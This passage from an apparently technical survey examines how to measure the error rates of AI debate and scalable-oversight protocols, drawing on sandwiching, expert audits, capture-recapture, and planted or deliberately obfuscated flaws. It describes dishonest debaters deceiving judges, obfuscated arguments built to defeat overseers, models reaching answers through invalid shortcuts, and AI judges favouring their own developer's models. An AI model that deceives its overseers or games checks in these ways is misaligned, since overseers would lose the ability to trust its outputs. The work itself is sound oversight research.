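Even a few errors in the reference answers can make $m$ large if the proposer is good. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and the proposer answers 90% of the other 970 questions correctly, making 97 real mistakes. If it also answers the remaining 30 questions correctly, the testers will mark 127 answers as wrong, and 24% of those will actually be correct. A judge with $f = 5\%$ and $s = 95\%$ will then appear to accept 26% of wrong answers. This overestimate grows as the proposer improves, because it makes fewer real mistakes while the number of faulty reference answers stays the same.

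Weak tests have the opposite effect. If the tests miss a flaw in a program, the testers record the program as correct and count the judge's acceptance as a success. Critics and judges may also tend to miss the same flaws. The measured $f$ could then be low because the tests removed the most difficult cases.

Expert-written exams have similar problems. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors designed to test models at the frontier of human knowledge. In September 2025, the research organization FutureHouse published an analysis concluding that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version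 with 1,000 questions, as Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported in "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5" (October 2026). The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes HLE-Diamond among its nine main evaluations.

Jiang and colleagues ran debates on multiple-choice questions from the original exam, and their judges were right only 33% to 44% of the time. Some of the verdicts marked wrong may have been correct. Rerunning the debates on the refined questions would show how many.

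When testers recheck debates that look like failures, they should also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes. Rechecking the apparent failures alone can only lower the measured error rate, because it misses wrong verdicts that match wrong reference answers.

### Leaked answers

Even a correct reference answer is no use for testing debate if the judge has memorized it. The problems in CodeContests+ come from public programming contests, so their solutions may be in the models' training data. A critic that has memorized the right answer also has an unfair advantage, because it can tell that an answer is wrong before looking for the flaw.

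Khan and colleagues checked for leaks by having the judge answer without the story or the debaters. With two options, a judge that can answer a share $c$ of the questions and guesses on the rest is right with probability $c + (1-c)/2$. The AI judges scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The human judges scored 60%, which corresponds to $c = 20\%$. They had probably not seen the answers, but they may have found some options more plausible than others. If they made no mistakes on those 20% of questions, their 12% error rate after debates would mean a 15% error rate on the rest.

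An average can hide a lot of variation between questions, so Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's belief before the debate to compare it with the judge's belief afterward. This comparison does not show what the debaters already knew. Testers can limit this problem by using questions written after the models' training data ends, or forecasts about events that have not yet happened.

### Right answers from invalid arguments

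A test that scores only the final answer can also count a bad argument as a success. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that models often reached correct answers to mathematics problems through illogical steps. They suspected memorization, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the models still did this. In one example, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. It gave the correct answer but asserted the main step without proof, claiming that a certain sequence gave the maximum. The critic accepted this claim and went on to check the arithmetic.

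*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied how common such shortcuts are in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A solution counted as a shortcut if it used guessing, searching or something similar in place of the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of AI models found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam questions. Among answers that received credit, the share that used shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

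Ren and colleagues checked the panel by having PhD-level experts label 300 solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound. Ren and colleagues conclude that the true shortcut rates are higher than the reported ones. That holds for the expert-labeled set, where 35% of solutions used shortcuts. But if the panel's two error rates were the same everywhere, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever shortcuts made up less than about 30% of solutions. The error rates do vary, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, far fewer than if it had wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. So the figures for the stronger models could be too high or too low.

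Some shortcuts are also valid arguments. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for six consecutive primes with that product. The model estimated the sixth root, tested numbers near it, and found six primes that worked. Ren and colleagues counted this as a shortcut because it avoided the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is correct, and a debate judge would have good reason to accept it. The share of correct answers with invalid support is therefore probably smaller than the share that used shortcuts.

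Still, such cases cause two problems for a debate test. If the judge accepts an invalid argument for a correct answer, the testers record a success, even though the judge might accept the same kind of argument for a wrong answer. If the critic exposes the invalid step and the judge rejects the answer, the testers record a false rejection, which penalizes the critic for finding a real flaw.

Testers can score the argument separately from the answer, for instance by listing the steps a sound argument must establish and checking each one. Elasky and colleagues plan to do this for mathematics. Choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess may also help. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on a physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, and in 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for, though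 they did not test this directly.

### Withholding the checking tool

The remaining concern is that questions with checkable answers may not be representative of questions whose answers can't be checked. When an answer is checkable, the critic may also have a short way to refute a wrong answer, even without the checking tool. In the tree problem, the judge only had to work through one small case.

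Testers can measure part of this advantage by varying the critic's tools. Kenton and colleagues suggested in their 2024 study that future experiments could give participants different access to tools, such as the ability to run code. For estimating an error rate, the most useful version would let the testers use the checking tool but withhold it from everyone in the debate. They would run debates about the same proposed answers under three conditions:

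- The critic can use the tool, for example by running the program on inputs of its choice.
- The critic has no tool and does not know whether the answer is right.
- The critic has no tool, but the testers tell it when an answer is wrong, without saying where the flaw is.

Suppose the judge accepts 50 of 500 wrong answers when the critic has the tool and 150 of the 500 when it doesn't. Then $f$ is 10% with the tool and 30% without it. A company whose target questions have no such tool should not rely on the 10% figure.

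The third condition helps separate obfuscation from carelessness. If the critic finds the flaw once told that one exists, it had missed a flaw it could have found. If it still can't find the flaw after a long search, and the proposer can't either, the argument meets the definition of an obfuscated argument for those debaters. Elasky and colleagues did not run this condition, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers their critics endorsed contained flaws the critics could have found.

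Removing the tool leaves the short refutation in place, so testers also need questions on which every known refutation is long. They could run a program for a trillion steps and ask the debaters to work out its output by reasoning alone. They could also choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask about the factors of the product, as in the RSA-2048 example. For each question, testers should record the length of the shortest refutation they know, and they should report $f$ separately for short and long refutations. If $f$ is much higher when refutations are long, an average over mostly short ones will underestimate the error rate on harder target questions.

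Even this design covers only questions with a definite answer. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgments or ambiguous correctness. Elasky and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample of the target questions before relying on debate. When no program, proof or later event can supply those labels, experts have to provide them.

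## Expert adjudication and sandwiching

Experts can supply the missing reference answers through sandwiching or audits. Sandwiching tests a protocol, such as debate, before anyone relies on it. People who lack the relevant knowledge use the protocol on a task that experts understand, and the testers compare the results with the experts' answers. An audit can sample the target questions directly. Experts take a random sample of debates that a judge has already decided and answer the same questions.

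### How sandwiching works

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the AI model being more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-level work out of the model without help from the more capable group. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could.

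*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced its answers are reliable, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then score the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the protocol and try again, until they can say whether any protocol of that type works and, if not, how often it fails. The goal is a protocol that works on the first attempt, because in real use no expert will be there to correct it. An error rate measured after many revisions on the same questions will therefore probably be too low.

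Their own experiment tested ordinary conversation with an AI assistant, not debate. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialized exams or about stories of roughly 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. Working alone, they got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. With the assistant they got 75% and 77% right, while published estimates for experts were 90% and about 94%. Confidence was a poor guide to the remaining errors, since the participants' combined answers at the maximum confidence of 99% were still wrong 19% of the time on exam questions and 12% of the time on story questions.

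The experiment also departed from the full procedure by using stored answers instead of experts and by showing participants the correct answer after each question, which let them learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one of the five participants in each group because those two, working without help, outperformed the model.

A sandwiching result can look good even if the non-experts never catch the model in a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts and found that participants had shorter conversations on the exam questions they got right. The researchers suggest that participants were partly just answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

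A calculation supports this. Unaided participants scored 57.2% on questions with four options, which is what someone would score by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. The model alone also scored 57.2%. If the participants had accepted its answer instead of guessing, they would have scored $0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572$, or 75.6%, assuming that the model did equally well on the questions they didn't know. With the model's help, they actually scored 75.4%. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, clearly below the 77% they scored. Recchia and colleagues also found no link on those questions between the length of a conversation and its success.

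A judge who simply defers to the model is in effect using the OpenTrust protocol, which provides no oversight. Testers should therefore compare any protocol with accepting the model's answer outright. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model.

### Debates with non-expert judges

Michael and colleagues used human debaters to stand in for AI systems that know more than the judge. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. One debater defended the correct answer to a question about the story, the other defended a wrong answer, and both could show the judge short verified quotations. The judge decided when to stop and received a small penalty for each extra round.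 On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story.

When human experts argued the cases, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

The percentages in the study's error analysis imply 24 wrong verdicts in the human debates. In 11 of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 8, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Better debaters and stricter rules could prevent many of these errors. But Michael and colleagues caution that the dishonest debaters may also have missed strong strategies, in which case the error rate with more skilled dishonest debaters would be higher than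 16%.

The reference answers were also imperfect. Three of the 24 errors involved a bad question or a plainly wrong reference answer. In ratings made after each debate, the debaters considered 10% of the reference answers ambiguous and another 3% probably or definitely wrong. Michael and colleagues estimated from this that even an ideal judge would match the reference answers only about 92.5% of the time.

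These judges lacked access to a text they could understand, whereas Carro and colleagues tested people who lacked specialist knowledge. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a three-round debate. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned the flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research, then gave up because the technology wasn't viable.

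Among the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they were judging, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, but only to 57.6%, which is compatible with guessing given 92 judges. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, and a final gap that size could easily arise by chance.

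Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. Of the five commercial models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly when judging without instructions to hold particular beliefs. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helped the commercial models little because they already knew most of the facts, and that the small models could not evaluate the arguments.

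None of these experiments had experts rule on the debates. Bowman's and Michael's teams used stored answers, and Carro and colleagues wrote their statements from specialist sources without asking experts to verify them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) comes closer to a task with no stored answer, but it does not study debate. It applies sandwiching to non-experts who describe in plain language the software they want an AI to build, and compares the results with what expert supervision would achieve. Expert adjudication is attractive mainly because it works on questions with no stored answer, and the debate experiments have not yet tested that.

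### Auditing verdicts when experts make mistakes

In an audit, testers draw a random sample of debates on the target questions, have experts decide each sampled question, and count how often the experts disagree with the judge. If the experts were always right, the disagreement rate would estimate the error rate, and the testers would not have to assume that the sampled questions were representative.

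Experts do make mistakes. Let $e$ be the error rate of debate, $r$ the error rate of the experts, and $c$ the share of questions on which both are wrong. If each question has two possible answers, the judge and the expert disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate is therefore

$$d = e + r - 2c.$$

Suppose debate gives the wrong answer on 2% of questions and experts on 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on $0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.1\%$ of questions, and they disagree on $2\% + 5\% - 0.2\% = 6.8\%$. In 1,000 debates, they would disagree 68 times, with debate wrong in 19 cases and the expert wrong in 49. Testers who treated every disagreement as a failure of debate would estimate its error rate at 6.8%, more than three times the true rate.

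If the testers know the experts' error rate, they can correct for it:

$$e = \frac{d - r}{1 - 2r} = \frac{0.068 - 0.05}{0.90} = 2\%.$$

The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed expert error rate. If the testers assume 5% but the experts actually err 6% of the time, the corrected estimate is 3.1%. If the experts err only 4% of the time, the estimate is 0.9%.

Obfuscated arguments create a worse problem, because they can mislead the experts as well as the judge. Suppose the experts read the transcripts and are misled by the same arguments as the judge, on the same 2% of questions, and neither makes any other mistakes. Then $e$, $r$ and $c$ are all 2% and the disagreement rate is zero, so the audit detects none of the judge's errors.

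If testers know $r$ but know nothing about how far the mistakes overlap, they can conclude only that

$$|d - r| \le e \le d + r.$$

If debate and the experts disagree on 6.8% of questions and the experts err on 5%, debate's error rate could be between 1.8% and 11.8%. If they never disagree, debate errs as often as the experts do. So an audit that finds no disagreement is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the experts rarely err on questions like these.

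Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they evaluate a diagnostic test and have no perfect test to compare it with. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 patients. One test was a laboratory culture that detected about 65% of infections. When the analysis treated the culture as perfect, it underestimated the other tests' specificity (the share of uninfected people they correctly cleared) by at least 10%, because it counted a test as wrong when it detected an infection that the culture had missed.

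### Making expert mistakes rarer and more independent

Testers can withhold the transcript and the verdict, so the experts have to answer the question from scratch. An experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows why this may matter. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

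Recchia and colleagues note that experts may be less prone to this bias than laypeople. But an expert checking an obfuscated argument is in a similar position, since nearly everything in it is correct.

An expert who works out the answer independently, without the transcript, can expose an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, even when no reader could refute it. Barnes's perpetual motion argument about the two pipes is an example of reaching the answer this way.

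Without the transcript, experts must do the whole task themselves, which may take days, while reading a debate takes an hour. They also miss any useful evidence the debaters found, so they may make more mistakes of their own. If withholding the transcript raises the experts' error rate from 5% to 10% but makes their mistakes independent of the judge's, their rate of disagreement with the judge rises to 11.6%, and the experts are wrong in 98 of every 116 disagreements. One compromise is to have experts record an answer first, then read the transcript and say whether they have changed their minds. Testers can then look more closely at the questions where the debate changed an expert's answer.

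More time and better tools can also reduce expert error. Michael and colleagues drew on a set of hard story questions that most readers got wrong when given 45 seconds with the text. Readers with unlimited time answered 89% of them correctly. Tools help most when they let an expert check a claim directly, for example by running a simulation instead of assessing an argument about what it would show. Time is less useful if people spend it looking for confirmation. Recchia's participants each had about 16 hours of research to do in total, and it did not make them more accurate than the model.

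Taking a majority vote among several experts reduces independent mistakes but not shared ones. If three experts each err independently on 5% of questions, the majority is wrong on only 0.7%. If instead 2% of questions mislead every expert, and each expert independently gets 3% of the remaining questions wrong, each still has an error rate of about 5%, but the majority is wrong on 2.3% of questions. Even a hundred experts could not bring that below 2%, and each extra opinion costs as much as the first.

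To save money, testers might consult a second expert only when the first disagrees with the judge. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. It would miss the cases in which the first expert and the judge agreed on a wrong answer. Rechecking only the apparent failures in a test with stored answers has the same problem.

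Replacing the experts with a strong AI model is cheaper still, but it can increase the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they made the same mistake. Some also substantially overstated the accuracy of models from their own developer.

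### Estimating each expert's accuracy

When several experts rate many of the same debates, testers can estimate each expert's accuracy without reference answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for medical records, in which several doctors may record different answers from the same patient.

Their model assigns each rater $j$ a probability $\theta_{j,k,l}$ of giving the label $l$ when the truth is $k$. It also includes the share $\pi_k$ of cases for which the truth is $k$. The calculation can start from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's accuracy against that guess, then uses those accuracies to update the probability of each possible truth, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If rater $j$ gives the label $y_j$, the updated probability is

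$$\Pr(\text{truth} = k \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j}.$$

This can overrule a majority, as Passonneau and Carpenter show in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) with an example that carries over to audits. Suppose 20% of verdicts are wrong and three experts have the following records:

| Expert | Flags a wrong verdict | Flags a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
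| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

Experts A and B flag a verdict as wrong, and expert C does not. The weight for "wrong" is $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975$. The weight for "correct" is $0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$. The probability that the verdict is wrong is $0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768)$, or about 11%, although two of the three experts flagged it. The probability is low because A and B often raise false alarms and C rarely misses a wrong verdict.

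Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the meanings of words in sentences. With up to 25 online workers per sentence, their approach cost less than half as much as the conventional one with trained annotators. Such savings are unlikely for questions that only a few specialists can answer.

The standard model needs the same independence assumption as the three-judge method of Ameur and colleagues. If an obfuscated argument misleads all three experts, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence for the wrong answer and raises its estimate of their accuracy. Simple measures of disagreement cannot detect this error either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that one common measure, vote entropy, is zero for any unanimous panel, whether it is right or wrong.

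Tests with AI raters suggest that the Dawid-Skene model may gain little over a majority vote when raters' mistakes overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models labeled four datasets, and all nine were wrong on 51 items. Dawid-Skene was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote on one dataset, 0.8 points more accurate on another, and about equal on the other two.

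Some newer models allow for correlated mistakes. Keddie and colleagues recommend them even when researchers are unsure whether the mistakes are correlated, because the loss of precision is small. But in their simulation, the errors of one test, the culture, were independent of the others'. In an audit of debates, an expert who never saw the transcript could serve as the independent test. If every rater has read the same persuasive argument, a shared mistake is hard to detect from their ratings.

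### Estimating how many errors the audits missed

Researchers can also use two audits of the same debates to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two teams independently audit the same 1,000 debates. The first finds 20 wrong verdicts and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Together they have found 25. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If its 15 findings are half of all the wrong verdicts, there are 30 in total:

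$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of wrong verdicts each team found, and $m$ is the number both found. By this estimate, five wrong verdicts remain unseen, and the error rate is 3.0% instead of 2.5%. With counts this small, the total number of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The calculation assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other error to be on the second. Suppose another 20 wrong verdicts rest on obfuscated arguments that neither team can see through. They appear on neither list, so the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 50 and the error rate is 5%. The estimate will also be too low in less extreme cases, whenever the errors that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes both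 teams look more thorough than they are.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If 5 of the first team's findings and 3 of the second's are the auditors' own mistakes, and all 10 shared findings are real, the corrected estimate is $15 \times 12 / 10 = 18$. The teams should therefore have someone confirm each finding before they apply the formula.

The method works better if the teams are unlikely to miss the same things. For example, one team could search the debate transcripts for flaws while the other answers the questions without seeing the transcripts. The second team might then catch an obfuscated argument that the first would have to accept. Neither team will catch it if the question can't be answered independently of the debate.

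### When no expert knows more than the debaters

In a sandwiching experiment, the experts are more capable than the model. An argument that is obfuscated for the debaters may still be clear to an expert, so testers can count failures that the debaters could not expose. This method no longer works once the debaters surpass every available expert.

One of the researchers on the Michael study explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, why sandwiching might still be informative. If debate brings non-experts up to expert level, that is evidence that experts who judge debates could get reliable answers beyond their own level. This inference assumes that debate helps experts go beyond their level about as well as it helps non-experts reach it, which the experiment can't test.

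Cotra suggested that researchers could compare experts who use a protocol with non-experts who use the same one. If the results depend mostly on the protocol, the two groups should reach similar answers. But they could also agree because they make the same mistakes, just as the experts and judge in an audit could be misled by the same arguments.

An audit is uninformative if the experts can only guess between two answers, because they will disagree with about half of the verdicts whatever the error rate is. It is also uninformative if they accept any argument they cannot refute, because they may then not disagree with any verdicts.

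## Planted flaws and deliberately obfuscated arguments

An expert who audits a debate can miss the same flaw that the debaters missed. Testers can avoid this problem by planting the flaw themselves. They change one step of a sound argument, record which step, and check whether the debate exposes the flaw.

### How the test works

In proposer-critic debate, the test has five steps:

1. The testers choose a question with a reference answer and an argument for that answer that experts have checked.
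2. They copy the argument, change one step so that it leads to a wrong answer, and record where the error is and why it is an error.
3. They confirm that the new answer really is wrong, for example by running tests on an altered program.
4. They run debates on both versions. The critic and the judge do not know which version they have, and the proposer does not know where the flaw is.
5. For each debate, they record whether the critic named the planted flaw and whether the judge rejected the answer.

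Alternatively, the testers can give a false claim to a red team, a group of people or models whose job is to make the debate fail. The red team can build the whole argument however it likes, including by following Barnes and Christiano's 2020 recipe.

The critic can find the flaw without convincing the judge, and the judge can reject an answer whose flaw the critic missed. Suppose 200 debates about flawed arguments end like this:

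| | Judge rejects the answer | Judge accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critic names the flaw | 135 | 15 |
| Critic does not name the flaw | 20 | 30 |

The critic's detection rate is 150/200, or 75%, and the judge's false acceptance rate $f$ is 45/200, or 22.5%. The critic had found the flaw in 15 of the 45 false acceptances.

The 20 rejections in the bottom row are harder to interpret. The judge may have noticed the flaw without help, or may distrust any argument that the critic complains about. The debates on sound arguments help distinguish these explanations. If the judge also rejects 40% of sound arguments when the critic offers only general doubts, the 20 rejections out of 50 are not evidence that the judge can spot flaws.

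### Early tests of critics

Researchers at OpenAI used deliberate flaws to test AI critics before anyone used such flaws in debate experiments of this kind. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write misleading summaries of short texts and record the flaws they intended. Other people then looked for problems in the summaries, and those who could see a model's critiques found the intended flaws 50% more often than those who could not.

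The same study used simple tasks for which a program could check both the answer and the critique. One was adding two six-digit numbers, where a valid critique identifies a wrong digit and gives the correct one. Flaws like this are easy to score, but they have very short refutations, so they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could point out the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, which suggests that even large models can detect flaws they do not articulate. A critic in this position resembles Barnes in the debate about the two pipes. Testers could therefore also ask the critic privately whether the argument is flawed. The best candidates for obfuscation are the arguments it calls flawed without being able to say where.

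McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used realistic programming tasks in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, each caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did.

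The AI critics also reported bugs that did not exist. A test that counts only the planted flaws a critic finds will favor a critic that objects to everything, which is another reason to include sound arguments.

McAleese and colleagues also collected natural bugs that people had noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. But the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already caught, so this comparison does not show that planted bugs are harder to catch in general. CriticGPT found hundreds of natural errors that people had missed, in training data they had rated as flawless.

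### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions and arguments in which experts had marked the errors, intended for research on debate and similar methods. In the paper's tests, a model read one solution, assessed whether it was correct, and described any error it found. These tests therefore measure whether a critic can find errors, but not whether a judge would believe the critic.

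Some of the errors are planted and others are natural:

- **Modified TheoremQA** contains 95 mathematics and science questions. GPT-4 altered a step in an expert's solution to each one, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the results.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** contains 191 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to make the errors subtler. The experts aimed to fool non-experts who had time to search the internet.
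- **Python650** contains 648 programming problems, about half of them paired with programs into which GPT-4 had put a bug. The researchers kept only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to recognize. They also generated arguments for and against each program, and programmers described what was wrong with the arguments.
- **Adversarial MedQA** contains GPT-4's answers to 319 medical questions, most of which it had answered incorrectly. Two clinicians reviewed each answer.
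- **CELS** contains 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban. Models argued for both possible answers to each question, and at least two experts reviewed every sentence.

Planted errors are easier to label than natural ones. In CELS, a sentence counted as flawed only if at least two reviewers objected to it. The researchers labeled 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%) ambiguous because only one reviewer objected to each. But a solution with a planted error can still reach the right answer. Four of the 95 altered TheoremQA solutions did so by coincidence, so testers who scored only the verdict would have marked the judge wrong for accepting them.

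The conference version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gives results for models up to o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows how often the best model described the same error as the experts:

| Dataset | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 87% | 91% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69% | 79% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Adversarial MedQA | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
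| Python650, arguments with a wrong conclusion | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
| Python650, bad arguments with a right conclusion | 40% | 26% (human experts) |
| CELS, law | 82% | 59% (human experts) |
| CELS, surgery | 82% | 85% (three clinicians, by majority) |
| CELS, Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |

These models came out in 2025 or earlier, so current critics probably find more flaws. Some of the misses are also disagreements about labels. On GPQA Diamond Plus, where the task was to identify the first error, o3 agreed with the experts only 79% of the time, even when it could compare the flawed solution with the correct one.

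Models did worst on arguments that reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find in arguments with wrong conclusions. A model that knows the right answer can work backward from it to the flaw. This is encouraging for debate, where the dangerous arguments are those for wrong answers, but an obfuscated argument is one in which knowing that the conclusion is wrong does not reveal the flaw.

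They also report how well models separated correct solutions from flawed ones, using an F1 score for correct solutions. The best model scored 0.80 on GPQA Diamond Plus, where half of the solutions were flawed. This score does not determine $f$, because a model could get 0.80 either by accepting every correct solution and half of the flawed ones or by accepting two-thirds of the correct solutions and none of the flawed ones. Results from a debate test should list $s$, $f$ and the detection rate separately.

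### Why detection rates vary

More recent tests used flaws planted in research papers, experimental designs and statistical models. None of them involved debate, but they show how much a detection rate depends on the way testers choose and score the flaws.

Scoring rules matter because a critic can object to the right part of an argument for the wrong reason. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in machine learning research designs, gives full credit only if a critique identifies the altered part, how it changed, and why the change causes a problem. Mentioning the same dataset or metric is not enough. Under looser rules, a critic could raise its detection rate by objecting to every step.

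Testers also lower the measured detection rate when they discard flaws that are too easy to find. *FLAWS* (2025) had AI models insert errors into scientific papers and then filtered them. For papers outside machine learning, it kept 32% of the errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 7% of those from GPT-5. If a critic could find all of the discarded GPT-5 errors and half of the remaining ones, its detection rate would be about 97% before filtering and 50% afterward. Both rates are correct, so a company would need to know whether the filtered or unfiltered errors more closely resemble the flaws in its own debates.

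Detection rates can also vary widely by type of flaw. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested an AI assessor on 33 altered descriptions of policy studies. The assessor caught 86% to 91% of the bad design choices but only 45% of the flaws that involved missing information. When it missed a flaw, it answered "unknown" instead of calling the study sound. In a debate, the effect of such an answer would depend on whether the judge treated it as a reason to reject.

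Repeating a test on the same flaw does not necessarily add much evidence. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model searched for flaws in programs that predict patients' risk of death or dependency. One flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious, which greatly changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. The model found it in all three runs. Another flaw reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, which changed the predictions for 18% of patients by a smaller amount. The model missed it in all three runs, although a fixed audit script found it. Testers should therefore measure how much evidence they have by the number of flaws tested rather than the number of runs.

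### Estimating the number of natural flaws

Software engineers use planted bugs to estimate how many real bugs remain in a program, a method called error seeding. It works like capture-recapture, except that the testers supply the marked animals. Suppose testers plant 50 flawed arguments among a company's real debates. The critics find 40 of them, along with 8 natural flawed arguments that nobody planted. The detection rate on planted flaws is 40/50, or 80%. If the critics also found 80% of the natural ones, the total number of natural flawed arguments is

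$$\hat N = \frac{n}{d_P} = \frac{8}{0.80} = 10,$$

where $n$ is the number of natural flawed arguments the critics found and $d_P$ is the detection rate on planted ones. By this estimate, two remain unfound. As with capture-recapture, someone should first confirm that the eight are real.

The calculation assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. If the detection rate on natural flaws is actually $d_N$, the estimate will on average be

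$$\hat N = N \times \frac{d_N}{d_P},$$

where $N$ is the true number. Suppose the critics find only 40% of natural flaws. Their 8 discoveries then imply 20 natural flawed arguments, of which 12 remain unfound instead of 2.

Obfuscated arguments make this worse because the critics may find none of them. Suppose there are 10 ordinary flawed arguments, of which the critics find 8, and 15 obfuscated ones, of which they find none. The estimate is still 10, but the true total is 25, and 17 remain unfound. Planting more ordinary flaws would make the estimate of $d_P$ more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

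If planted flaws are harder to detect than natural ones, the estimated failure rate will be too high. This could easily happen, since McAleese's contractors tried to make their bugs hard to find. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) acknowledges that its constructed errors probably differ from those in real papers, and Recchia and colleagues make a similar point about the errors of deceptive models. Without a sample of natural flaws that includes the hard-to-detect ones, testers cannot tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

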